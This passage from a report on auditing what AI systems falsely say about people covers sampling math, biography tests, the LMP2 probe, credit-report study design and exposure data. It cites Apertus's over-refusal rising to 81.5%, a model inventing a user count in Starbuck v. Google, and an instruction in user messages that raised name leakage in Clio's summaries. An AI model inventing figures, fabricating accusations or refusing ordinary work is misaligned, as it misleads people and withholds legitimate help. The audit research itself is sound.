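The agreement score equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for two graders who choose labels at random. The people who reviewed the five-label verdicts for Xu and colleagues reached 0.94. Graders would probably agree less often on how damaging a sentence is, since that calls for more judgement.

### How many names an audit needs

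Serious misdescription may be rare, in which case a small audit will usually miss it. If a system defames one name in 1,000, a random sample of 300 names has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including none of the affected names. An audit needs about 3,000 names (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) for a 95% chance of including at least one.

By the same arithmetic, if an auditor checks n names and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 names that is 1%, or 10,000 out of a million small firms.

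Measuring the rate of defamation requires a larger sample than finding one case. If the true rate is 1 per 1,000 names, a sample of 3,000 would contain three defamed names on average, and a count of three is compatible with rates from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. An auditor would need about eight cases, and so about 8,000 names, to estimate the rate to within a factor of two.

These figures assume that the audit detects every affected name in its sample. The next table shows how they change if the system produces the false claim in only one answer out of ten.

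| Answers collected per name | Chance of catching an affected name | Names needed for a 95% chance of one case | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 41% | 7,300 | 36,600 |
| 22 | 90% | 3,300 | 73,000 |

If adding names takes no extra effort, asking once about each of many people is the most efficient way to find out whether a system defames anyone. But calculating exposure also requires the share of answers that contain the damaging claim, so a good compromise is to ask about every name once, then a hundred times about each name that produced a damaging answer.

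### Why names are the unit and not queries

Errors in answers about the same person tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as a namesake with a criminal record. Asking ten questions about each of 300 people may be an easier way to get 3,000 answers, but there is still a 74% chance that none of the 300 is affected, in which case all 3,000 answers will be clean.

Statisticians allow for correlation between observations about the same name with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per name and ρ is the correlation between them. The auditor divides the total number of observations by the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent observations. If ρ is 1, ten answers about one person count as one answer.

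In Varga's study, 1,400 answers about 100 companies cited 2,062 sources, or about 20 per company. The models invented 52.7% of the sources for well-known companies, with a margin of error of 2.9 points either way. The margin is that narrow only if the sources are independent. If sources for the same company are correlated at even 0.1, the design effect is about three and the margin grows to five points. The rate for little-known companies was 37.9%, so the gap between the two groups would remain, but it would be less certain than the published figures suggest.

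Estimating lost sales requires knowing what share of the answers people read are false. An audit of names can still provide this share if the auditor weights each name and wording by how often people search for it.

### Drawing more names from the risky groups

An auditor who samples a company register at random will spend most of the effort on firms that probably have no problem. The auditor can do better by dividing the register into groups, or strata, and drawing more names from those where errors seem likely.

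Shared names are the most obvious risk. Both the Aachen doctor and the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle had another man's history attached to their names, and a register shows which of its members have a namesake. Line of business also matters, because court reporters and criminal lawyers appear in texts about other people's crimes. The effect of fame is harder to judge. Models have less information about obscure firms, but Varga found more invented sources for famous ones, perhaps because a model is more likely to produce details about a name it recognises. Because the evidence is so thin, an auditor should include plenty of both famous and obscure firms.

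Suppose a tenth of the names on a list belong to a risky group in which the system defames 8 in 1,000, while it defames about 0.2 in 1,000 of the others. The overall rate is still about one in 1,000. But a sample of 300 names from the risky group would have a 9% chance of missing every case, compared with 74% for 300 names drawn at random from the whole list.

To estimate the overall rate, the auditor needs names from both groups and must weight each group's result by its share of the list. The estimate is most precise when the number of names sampled from each group is proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a rate p. Here, that means taking 40% of the sample from the risky tenth. The audit then needs half as many names as a simple random sample to reach the same precision. If the auditor guesses wrong about which group is risky, the estimate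 is less precise but still unbiased, as long as the weights are right.

### Biography tests and their famous subjects

AI developers already have a standard test of what models state about individuals. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) explains that FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the share of claims in a model's answer that a checker can verify against Wikipedia. In an example from *It's All Training* (2026), researchers ask a model about the Roman general Scipio Africanus. A second model splits the answer into claims, such as that he was a statesman, checks each against his Wikipedia article and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A true claim that Wikipedia leaves out lowers the score, because only supported claims count towards it.

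OpenAI published FActScore error rates alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, seven models working from memory had rates from 3.7% to 37.7%. In its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, five models with web search had rates from 1.0% to 5.7%. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* attributes the 1.0% to GPT-5 and the 5.7% to o3, an earlier model. Web access helps a great deal with this kind of question.

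An error rate per fact makes the risk to each person look smaller than it is. Answers in the Scipio test typically contain between 5 and 25 facts. If 1% of facts are wrong and errors are independent, a biography with 20 facts has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Adding harmless details also improves the score. One invented conviction is an error rate of 20% among five facts and 4% among 25, though the person is no better off. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) criticises such scores because a model can also do well by saying very little, which is a fault in a reference work but does not misdescribe anyone. When the paper's scoring also counted how much of the relevant information each model included, the ranking of the models changed in every language tested.

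The more serious problem is that these tests cover prominent people. Everyone in the Scipio test has a Wikipedia article, because the researchers drew their subjects from a pool of 52,183 such articles. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the subject as well known and instructs the model to leave out anything it is unsure of. Hardly any user would add that when asking about a plumber. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether AI systems can find more than 10,000 obscure facts, but the facts concern 400 members of the world's political elites.

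OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe a different test, in which the company reran conversations where users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 2025 biography figures probably overstate the problem today. But the test includes a conversation only if the user noticed the mistake, so it tends to leave out the most harmful misdescriptions.

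### A test with private people

The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public institutions, tested for defamation of private people before releasing version 1.5. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe a user who looks up a real person and receives partly wrong, prejudicial information. The testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would treat a nonexistent lawsuit as real. They also checked whether it would write a biography accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. They ran both tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

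The model usually refused to write about private people. When it did write something, it added disclaimers or produced text that did not reasonably point to a real person. It rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian, which the testers had included as a language with little training text. Results varied a lot from name to name. The testers judged the model better than other commonly used open models and did not block its release.

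Xu, Turki and colleagues don't report how many names they tested or the error rates, so readers can't work out how rare a problem the test could have detected. Even if they had tested 300 names and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been 1%. Apertus also refuses many other prompts. On a set of difficult prompts meant to reveal unnecessary refusals, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% early in its final training to 81.5% at release. Some of those prompts should be refused, but a model that refuses this often will score well on any defamation test. A company that builds a product on Apertus might add web search or train it to refuse less, and would then have to test it again.

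Despite these gaps, this is a rare example of a developer looking for the harm directly. Most test for other things before release.

### News organisations as the misdescribed party

When a chatbot credits an article to the wrong newspaper, it misdescribes at least one publisher and perhaps two. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT Search quotations from known sources and asked where they came from. Aral and colleagues report that ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts, or 73%. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time, and xAI's Grok did so 94% of the time.

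These rates are far higher than the 4.1% of claims that conflicted with their cited pages in AI Overviews, partly because the task is different. Tracing a quotation is hard, and few readers ask a chatbot to do it. The companies have also since replaced the products tested. The harm varies too, since a newspaper credited with a false story could lose readers' trust, which is more serious than missing credit for a good one.

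The Tow Center's testers chose each quotation themselves, so they knew the right answer before they asked. This avoids the checking that makes other audits expensive. An auditor could do the same for people by choosing doctors whose licensing board lists no sanctions against them and asking an AI system whether the board has ever disciplined each one. Every "yes" would be a misdescription, and the auditor wouldn't have to split the answer into claims or search court records to prove it.

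## Audits in which people check what is said about them

The person an AI answer describes is often the best source for checking it. A licensing board can confirm that it has never disciplined a doctor, but no public record lists where most private people work, what they studied or whether they are ill. Criminal records exist, but outsiders usually can't see them, while the person described knows whether they have ever been to prison.

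In *ProPILE*, Kim, Yun and colleagues described an early tool that works this way. People enter several facts about themselves, and the tool asks a model for one more, such as the phone number that goes with a name and an e-mail address. The researchers were looking for leaks of private data, so a wrong phone number was a good result. An auditor looking for misdescription can use the same method but has to study the wrong answers.

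### How LMP2 questions a model

LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe) is a newer tool that runs in a web browser. Staufer and Morehouse (*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, 2026) built it on WikiMem, a collection of test sentences from Staufer (*What Should LLMs Forget?*, 2025). WikiMem covers 243 kinds of fact about people, from occupation to criminal convictions. For each kind, it has several sentences with gaps for a name and a value. The sentences are worded differently because small changes in wording can change what a model produces.

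The original WikiMem method fills the gap with the true value and then with false ones, called counterfactuals. It measures how unexpected the model finds each sentence, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for more likely text. The score for a person h and a value v is:

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

Here h₀ is a neutral subject such as "this person", h′ stands for similar names, and α is a weight. The first bracket measures how much more readily the model accepts "dentist" after this name than after "this person". The second part subtracts the effect that similar names would have. The method counts a fact as learned if a true value scores higher than all the false ones in most wordings. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people and found that the models had learned more about people with a larger web presence.

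Chatbot companies generally don't let outsiders score sentences of their choice, so LMP2 uses a workaround:

1. A user, say Anna Novak, enters her name, picks three of 50 attributes and types in the true values. For residence, she enters Prague.
2. LMP2 shortens Prague to "Pr" and generates 20 random two-letter beginnings, such as "Wu" and "En".
3. It puts each beginning into up to five sentences, such as "Anna Novak lives in Pr" and "Anna Novak is based in Wu".
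4. It tells the model to correct the broken last word and return nothing else. One true value leads to 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 prompts.
5. It collects the completions and discounts those that the model would also give for "this person".

If the model returns "Prague" even after "Wu", it probably links the name with the city. The user then sees two scores. Association strength is each value's share of the evidence, based mostly on how often the value came up and partly on the probability the model gave it. Confidence measures how far one value dominates the others, and if it is below 15%, LMP2 reports no meaningful association. Neither score measures whether a value is correct. When Staufer and Morehouse asked models which websites famous people had accounts on, average confidence was about 57%, but only about 2% of the answers were right.

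### What models produced about famous and ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Confidence was higher for the famous people, as it should be if the method detects real knowledge. The larger commercial models were much more accurate than the small open ones. For invented names, most models gave stock answers, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

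In a survey of 155 EU residents, 60% wanted to try a tool for checking what a language model produces about them. In two further studies, 303 residents of 19 EU countries used one such tool, LMP2, to check what GPT-4o produced about them. The top answer from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, was correct 45% of the time.

| Attribute | Participants who checked it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
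| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Criminal convictions | 3 | 33% |

GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 attributes. The evidence for two of the 11 is weak, because only eight people checked one and only three checked the other. The attribute checked by eight people was the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of them, presumably by answering zero.

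It did badly on the facts that customers and employers would look up, naming the right occupation for two of 30 people and the right employer for one of seven. The method may explain part of this, since LMP2 often shortens "New York" to "New" and has similar trouble with dates. Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, but 72% of participants wanted AI companies to erase or correct what models generate about them.

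### Stored knowledge and guesses from a name

A model can get a fact about a person right with no information beyond their name. It can guess Anna Novak's sex and perhaps her native language, because Anna is usually a woman's name and Novak is common in Central Europe. Participants who thought their name revealed their background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the others. A full date of birth is much harder to guess, because a random guess has less than a one in 35,000 chance of being right. GPT-4o and GPT-5 usually gave the correct birthdays of famous people, which suggests that the dates were in their training text.

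Staufer and Morehouse doubt that GPT-4o was just guessing the most common value, because it also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But LMP2 may have helped it, because the tool sends the first two letters of the true answer, and "bl" leaves little choice except blue. The tool also uses random beginnings, but these always include a vowel, so "bl" could only have come from the participant. This affects five of the 105 prompts, and for famous people it hardly mattered whether the tool used no random beginnings or fifty. The hint could matter more for ordinary people, about whom a model has far less information.

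The wrong outputs mostly show what a model produces by default when it has no information, rather than what a chatbot would tell a stranger. A sentence that begins "Anna Novak was convicted of" has no true ending if she has never been convicted, and an instruction to finish the last word pushes the model to name a crime. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might reply that it has no information about her. An audit of misdescription therefore needs complete answers to questions that people would really ask.

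### Why these audits are difficult

*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026) describes problems that Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues ran into. Adding "from Stuttgart" to a shared name helps to identify the right person but can also push the model towards stereotypes about people from Stuttgart. Several answers can also be true at once, because someone may have two employers or speak three languages. LMP2 works only in English and covers facts that are easy to check, so it leaves out opinions about someone's work, which can do as much damage.

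Participants also rarely checked the subjects that mattered most. In the first survey, people worried most about their phone number, home address and medical conditions, yet fewer than 3% of LMP2's users checked their phone number or a medical condition. Only three of 303 people checked criminal convictions, the attribute closest to the accusations in the German court cases.

LMP2 tests a model without web search, and search can change the results greatly. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems about 30 consenting computer scientists and checked the answers by hand. Without search, no more than 7% of any model's claims were correct. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% without search to 71% with it, and to 92% when it could also reason before answering. Several other models stayed below 10% even with search. Academics have unusually detailed web pages, so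 results would probably be worse for people with less information online, such as plumbers.

### The credit-report study

An older study shows how to connect errors about people with their consequences. Three American credit bureaus hold files on about 200 million people's debts, and lenders use credit scores calculated from these files. Early estimates of how common errors were differed widely. A 1992 study for the industry, which counted only errors that people disputed after being refused credit, implied that errors had caused 0.24% of refusals. In 2004 a consumer group that counted mistakes of any kind reported that 79% of credit reports contained them.

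Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, to study the accuracy of credit reports. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), its staff drew a random sample from the credit bureaus' files and sent 28,549 invitations. They offered participants $25, or $75 if their credit scores were below average, because people with lower scores were less likely to reply. Trained staff reviewed 2,968 reports over the phone with 1,001 people. Only mistakes in information that affects credit scores counted, so a misspelt address did not. Staff prepared a dispute letter for anyone who found such a mistake, and the bureau then decided whether to change the file.

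FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, recalculated the scores from a frozen copy of each original report, changing only the disputed items. Otherwise a new score might also have reflected other changes, such as the person paying off a loan in the meantime.

| Outcome | Participants | Share of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| A bureau changed at least one item | 206 | 21% |
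| Credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk class for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

By the broad definition, 21% of the participants had an error, but only about one in 20 had one that was likely to raise the cost of a car loan. The 21% falls to 9.7% if an error counts only when the bureau accepted everything the participant disputed. The bureau's decision doesn't prove whether an item was false, because a bureau must delete an item it can't verify and may keep a false one if the lender insists.

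A study by PERC, a research group with funding from the credit-reporting industry, used a similar method but found that correcting errors moved only 0.5% of reports into a better risk class, compared with 2.2% in the FTC's study. PERC (2017) calculates that its figure would be a little over 1% if its participants had disputed errors about as often as the FTC's did. The phone help that staff gave in the FTC's study probably made a difference, since PERC's participants read their reports alone with a guidebook.

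### The same design for AI answers

An auditor could draw small firms from a company register and private people from a random sample of addresses. At the FTC's response rate of 3.9%, the auditor would need to deliver about 25,600 invitations to get 1,000 participants. Staff should ask every AI system the same questions about each participant, because people who choose their own questions avoid the sensitive ones. Participants can still refuse a topic, as long as the auditor reports how many did. The questions should contain only what a stranger would know. A customer may type just a name and a town, and a longer description could keep the AI system from confusing the participant with a namesake, which is an error the audit is meant to find.

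Staff would save the answers and go through them with the participant, who marks each claim as true, false, out of date or about someone else. The last label records entity confusion, which is hard for an outsider to detect. Some participants will deny accusations that are true, so for serious claims staff should ask for a document, such as a criminal-record certificate or company accounts. The auditor can then publish a low estimate of the rate of false claims, which counts only those the documents disprove, and a high estimate, which also counts those that only the participant says are false.

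The credit study shows why thresholds matter when grading severity. A 25-point change may make no difference to a borrower, while a single point can move someone into another risk class. Similarly, a false claim that a firm's licence has expired could lose an electrician every job but hardly affect a bookshop. Graders therefore need to know what the participant does for a living and who is likely to look them up.

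To measure the effect of a false statement in an AI answer, an auditor can take a saved answer, correct only that statement, and show the two versions to separate groups of customers or hiring managers. Since the rest of the text is the same, any difference between the groups' choices beyond chance comes from the false statement. This comparison replaces FICO's recalculation because no formula turns an AI answer into a score.

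Most of the cost would be for recruitment, participant payments and staff time. Suppose auditors send 28,500 invitations, the number the FTC sent, to recruit 1,000 participants. If each invitation takes two letters at $1 a letter, participants are paid $50 on average, and each case takes three hours of staff time at $40 an hour, the total is about $227,000. The AI answers might add only $3,000, since Chen and colleagues spent less than $3 per person on much longer searches. At the same cost per participant, an audit with the 3,000 participants needed to find a one-in-1,000 problem would cost roughly $690,000.

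With firms, an auditor can save money by asking an AI system about 30,000 of them and contacting only those for which the answer contains a serious accusation. But if 30 firms are falsely accused and 3.9% reply, the auditor will hear from about one. A letter that quotes the accusation would get more replies, but mostly from firms that can refute it, so the auditor can't tell from a firm's silence whether the accusation is true.

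### Who volunteers

If 1% of people are the subject of a false accusation and they are twice as likely as others to take part, the measured rate will be about 2%. The FTC worried that people who suspected an error would be keener to join, and its participants had more than twice as many accounts under dispute as the people who declined. But participants were also better educated than the general population, which would lower the estimate because better-educated people in the study had fewer errors.

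With AI answers, the first bias may be weaker because few misdescribed people know about the problem, but people with something to hide may stay away. For firms, an auditor can measure the bias by collecting answers about every invited firm and comparing the rate of serious accusations between those that join and those that don't. Doing this for private people would mean sending an AI company the names of people who haven't agreed to it. Comparing the age and region of those who join and those who don't is safer, but it is a weaker check.

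### Corrections that reach the AI company

An audit necessarily gives the AI company the names of the participants, and an audit that uses LMP2 also gives it the first letters of the true answers. If participants correct a chatbot during the conversation, the company may store the corrections or train a later model on them. Answers about the participants could then improve while answers about everyone else stay the same, and a second audit of the same people would overstate the progress. If an audit asks accusing questions, thousands of searches that pair a person's name with "fraud" could also lead a search engine to suggest the word to other users.

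To limit the audit's effect on its own results, staff should ask the questions themselves, use a new session each time, turn off any setting that allows training on conversations, and keep the corrections in their own records. They should also leave some randomly chosen names out of the first round. If the answers in a second round are better for the participants than for these names, the audit has probably affected the results.

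### Distress

Few people seemed upset by what LMP2 showed them. Staufer and Morehouse report that 68% of reactions were neutral, 11% were confused and 9% were surprised. But most participants had looked at things like their eye colour. Reading a false claim that you were convicted of child abuse, as Martin Bernklau did, would probably be more upsetting, and a participant who discovers such a claim in an audit may have no quick way to stop the AI from repeating it. By contrast, people with errors in their credit reports had a legal dispute process that usually took 30 to 45 days.

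Before participants agree to take part, staff should tell them that the answers may contain serious false accusations. Staff can describe an accusation in general terms and let the person decide whether to read it, preferably by phone rather than in an unexpected letter. Staff should also give a copy of the saved answer to anyone who wants to complain.

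## How many people read a false answer, and what they did next

The kitchen example assumed, without real data, that 180 false answers a month reached searchers and that a quarter of the would-be buyers among them went elsewhere. Estimating actual exposure requires records of what appeared on people's screens, and AI companies hold most of those. Uptake is harder to measure because logs don't show whether a reader believed what they read.

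### Sources of exposure data

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Every stored answer that contains a name | Answers the provider didn't keep, and whether a statement is false |
| Court-ordered disclosure | The same logs, opened to one plaintiff | Everyone who doesn't sue |
| Browsing panel | What people do after a search | Rarely searched names, and often the exact text on the page |
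| Donated chat histories | The exact questions and answers | People who don't volunteer, and chats they delete first |
| Search-volume data | How often people search for a name | What the answer said, and all use of chatbots |

A provider can count the stored answers that mention a name, but it may not have kept every answer, as Google's defence in the Munich case suggests.

In an American lawsuit, a plaintiff can demand the provider's records during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The kitchen firm would need to ask for a search of all the logs for its name, because a random sample could easily miss the false claim. If a chatbot handles a billion conversations a month and 180 of them contain the claim, a random sample of a million conversations has an 84% chance of containing none of the 180.

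Browsing panels have the same problem with rare names. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults through March 2025 and recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages. If the roughly 265 million adults in the United States make 3,000 searches a month for the kitchen firm, a panel of 900 will make about one such search every eight years. The researchers also collected the results pages later, on 10 and 11 April, so the text they saved may differ from what a panellist saw in March. Software that saves each page as it loads would fix the mismatch, but the panel would still make too few searches for rare names.

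Search-volume data work better for small firms. Google Trends gives volumes for trending searches, which rarely include a local business, but Google Search Console shows website owners many of the searches in which their site appeared. These figures count searches, so one worried customer may account for several.

A search also doesn't guarantee that the user saw the whole answer. Google cuts off long overviews until the user clicks "Show more", so an auditor should note whether the false sentence appears in the part that everyone sees. The Munich overviews opened with "Yes", so users could read the worst part without clicking.

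### Repeated searches and one-off chats

Search summaries are easier to study than chats because many people type the same few words. If 2,400 people a month search for a firm's name, an auditor who runs that search a hundred times will see roughly the range of answers those people see. In a chat, earlier messages affect the answer, and one user may ask about the firm after twenty messages about worktops while another pastes in a quote and asks whether the price is fair. An auditor can measure how often a standard question produces the false claim, but outsiders generally can't find out how many people ask a chatbot a similar question.

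A false claim can also appear in search summaries on some days and not others. The kitchen firm's searches produce 1,200 AI answers a month, or 40 a day. Suppose the claim appears in 45% of answers for ten days and in none for the other twenty. The exposure is still 180 false answers, but an auditor who tests on a single day and scales up to the month will report either 540 or zero. The auditor should spread the tests over the month and multiply each day's share of false answers by that day's searches.

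### The 2,843,917 users in Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in 2025. According to Claims Journal (2026), he alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini chatbot, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him, linked him to a well-known white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. He claims in the lawsuit that approximately 2,843,917 unique users received defamatory information about him, a figure that comes from the output of Google's own AI.

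A chatbot has no access to its maker's usage logs unless engineers have connected it to them, but it still produces a number when asked how many people saw a statement. The phrase "approximately 2,843,917" is odd because approximate figures are usually rounded. The lawsuit also accuses Google's AI of inventing facts about Starbuck, which makes the AI's output a poor source for how many people read those claims.

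A simple way to test a model's figure for how many people read a false answer is to ask the same question in twenty new sessions. Numbers from a log should agree or rise slowly, while invented ones will usually vary widely. But a model can repeat an invention, so agreement would not prove the figure, and only the usage records could show whether it is correct.

In November 2025 Google asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025), a Reuters report, says the company argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". If Starbuck did generate some of the answers himself, those answers misled no one, because he was their only reader and knew they were false.

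On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. American judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm the 2.8 million figure. The case now goes to discovery (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*), which could produce real records. The lawsuit also raises the possibility of using the AI's statements to prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the claims were false or seriously doubted them, a theory discussed in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026). The same objection applies to this theory, because a model has no better access to what Google's staff knew than to the company's logs.

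The claim of a huge audience has spread. *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI incidents, states as fact that millions of users saw the false statements.

### Log analysis that removes names

Anthropic studies how people use its Claude models with Clio, a tool designed to protect users' privacy. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other proper nouns. Clio groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Claude then describes each remaining group and rates how easily the description could identify someone, and Clio removes those that score badly.

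This protects privacy but removes information needed to count how many people saw a false claim. Clio could show that many people ask whether a tradesman is trustworthy. But if the false claim were about one kitchen firm, the first step would normally remove the firm's name, and the second would remove the whole group if few people had asked about similar things.

Clio sometimes fails to remove names from its summaries. Pham and colleagues built AMBENCH, a collection of more than 12,000 real human names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. When the researchers put these names into simulated conversations, an average of 3.9% of Clio's summaries still contained them. The figure rose to 18.2% when the user's message also included an instruction to keep the name intact. For 200 common American first names, it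 was about 7.6% with or without that instruction, mostly because names like Austin and Virginia are also places.

Scaling up from the names that survive can't give an estimate of exposure, because survival rates vary with what the name resembles. With the added instruction, 35% of names resembling minerals survived, compared with 0.8% of those resembling organisations.

A provider could instead build a tool that looks for names, but the tool would miss some people if it relied on a language model to recognise them. In a separate test, GPT-5 identified 97% of the common names as human but only 72% of the AMBENCH names, so exposure counts would be too low for people with unusual names. Newer models generally recognised more of these unusual names. A plain text search for a known name avoids the problem, though it also finds everyone else with that name.

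### Few readers open the sources

The Pew panel is more useful for studying what people do after seeing an AI answer. Only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. At that rate, about two of the 180 false answers about the kitchen firm would lead someone to open a source.

Panellists clicked an ordinary result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of the others. Both differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the query and each person's habits. This doesn't prove that the overviews caused the differences, but Agarwal and Sen also found in a randomised experiment that overviews reduce clicks.

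The 1% covers only the next page a person visited and only the first three cited sources. On a phone, Google may not show any sources until the user taps "Show more". Most searches matter less than a search for a builder, and someone about to pay a large deposit may check more carefully. People who don't click may have ignored the overview, so a low click rate doesn't mean everyone else believed it.

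### Links raise trust, and warnings do little

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested what makes people trust an AI answer. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They randomly assigned people to see the text in different forms. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

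| Change to the AI answer | Effect on trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Presenting it as an ordinary search result | +0.04 |
| Adding source links | +0.09 |
| Adding an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 |
| Colouring sentences by how well web sources support them | −0.16 |

Links have a real but small effect, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary). The first effect in the table disappeared under a stricter statistical test, so people seem to trust the same text about equally whether or not they think an AI wrote it.

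Li and Aral also replaced some of the links with bad ones, and trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. However, they replaced just one link per answer, and most of the bad links were broken, whereas the Munich link led to a working page about another company. Only two of the nine questions tested a link of that kind. The estimate for those two was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.13 points either way, more than the whole benefit of having links. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* supports the general conclusion with a harsher test, in which participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random.

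The explanation in the table told participants that AI search can misrepresent facts, but it did not change their trust. Although it also praised the system's safeguards, the result weakens the case of companies that rely on general disclaimers. Marking the specific sentences that other websites contradicted did lower trust.

### From attitudes to purchases

Uptake requires the reader both to trust an answer and to act differently. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one at the top or in the middle of the page that stressed either benefits or harms.

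Summaries shifted people's attitudes towards the view they presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also reduced people's intention to do the activity described, by 0.21 standard deviations, while those about benefits had no clear effect on intentions. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that summaries about harms have a stronger effect. A summary at the top of the page, where Google puts its overviews, changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but position made no clear difference to intentions.

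An effect of 0.21, which researchers usually call small, can lose a firm a lot of sales. In the kitchen example, 10% of the prospective customers who read the false claim would otherwise have bought. Suppose willingness to buy follows a bell curve, and only people above some threshold buy. If everyone's willingness drops by 0.21 standard deviations, the 10% becomes 6.8%, so the claim puts off about a third of the buyers. This conversion is rough, because health topics differ from kitchen fitters and people often don't act on their stated intentions.

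In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to a real purchase. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, then the other. After each stage they rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy. The researchers took real AI summaries from Amazon and made a second version of each that kept the topics and structure but reversed the judgements, changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", for example.

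On average, an AI summary moved purchase intent by 0.6 points, upwards if the summary was positive and downwards if it was negative. The study's statistical model implies that a negative summary lowered intent by about 1.35 points when people saw it before the reviews and 0.56 points when they saw it afterwards. Positive summaries raised it by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because people already liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions, so their intent had more room to fall than to rise. A customer who looks up a firm on a friend's recommendation would also start with a favourable view.

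Participants kept their purchase ratings the same after reading 60% of the AI summaries that agreed with the reviews and 48% of those that conflicted with them. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews than with the summaries. Good reviews may protect a firm from a false AI answer if customers go on to read them.

Asking customers whether an AI answer influenced them does not reliably measure uptake. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even when the summary had affected them more.

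A smaller experiment at the University of California San Diego found a large effect in the other direction. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 84% of participants said they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original. The paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, and the university's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, both describe this as "32% more likely". The difference is 32 percentage points, which means buying was about 62% more likely. Only 70 people took part, so the exact size is uncertain. The models had changed the tone of about a quarter of the texts they summarised, which suggests that a summary can affect sales without inventing any facts.

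*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* provides some evidence from actual sales. It compares sellers on Amazon before and after the site introduced AI summaries. Sellers who probably used fake reviews received more positive summaries than others with similar ratings, and their sales ranks improved more than their competitors' did. This could harm an honest competitor even if its own summary is accurate. However, the comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and sellers who manipulate reviews may have changed other things at the same time.

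### The reader who did not believe it

In Walters v. OpenAI, the only known reader of the false embezzlement claim was a journalist who had the real legal complaint and did not believe the claim. Exposure was one reader and uptake was zero, so multiplying the quantities in the chain gives a loss of zero, however serious the accusation. An advertiser who looked up Walters before buying time on his radio show would not have had the complaint to check the claim against.

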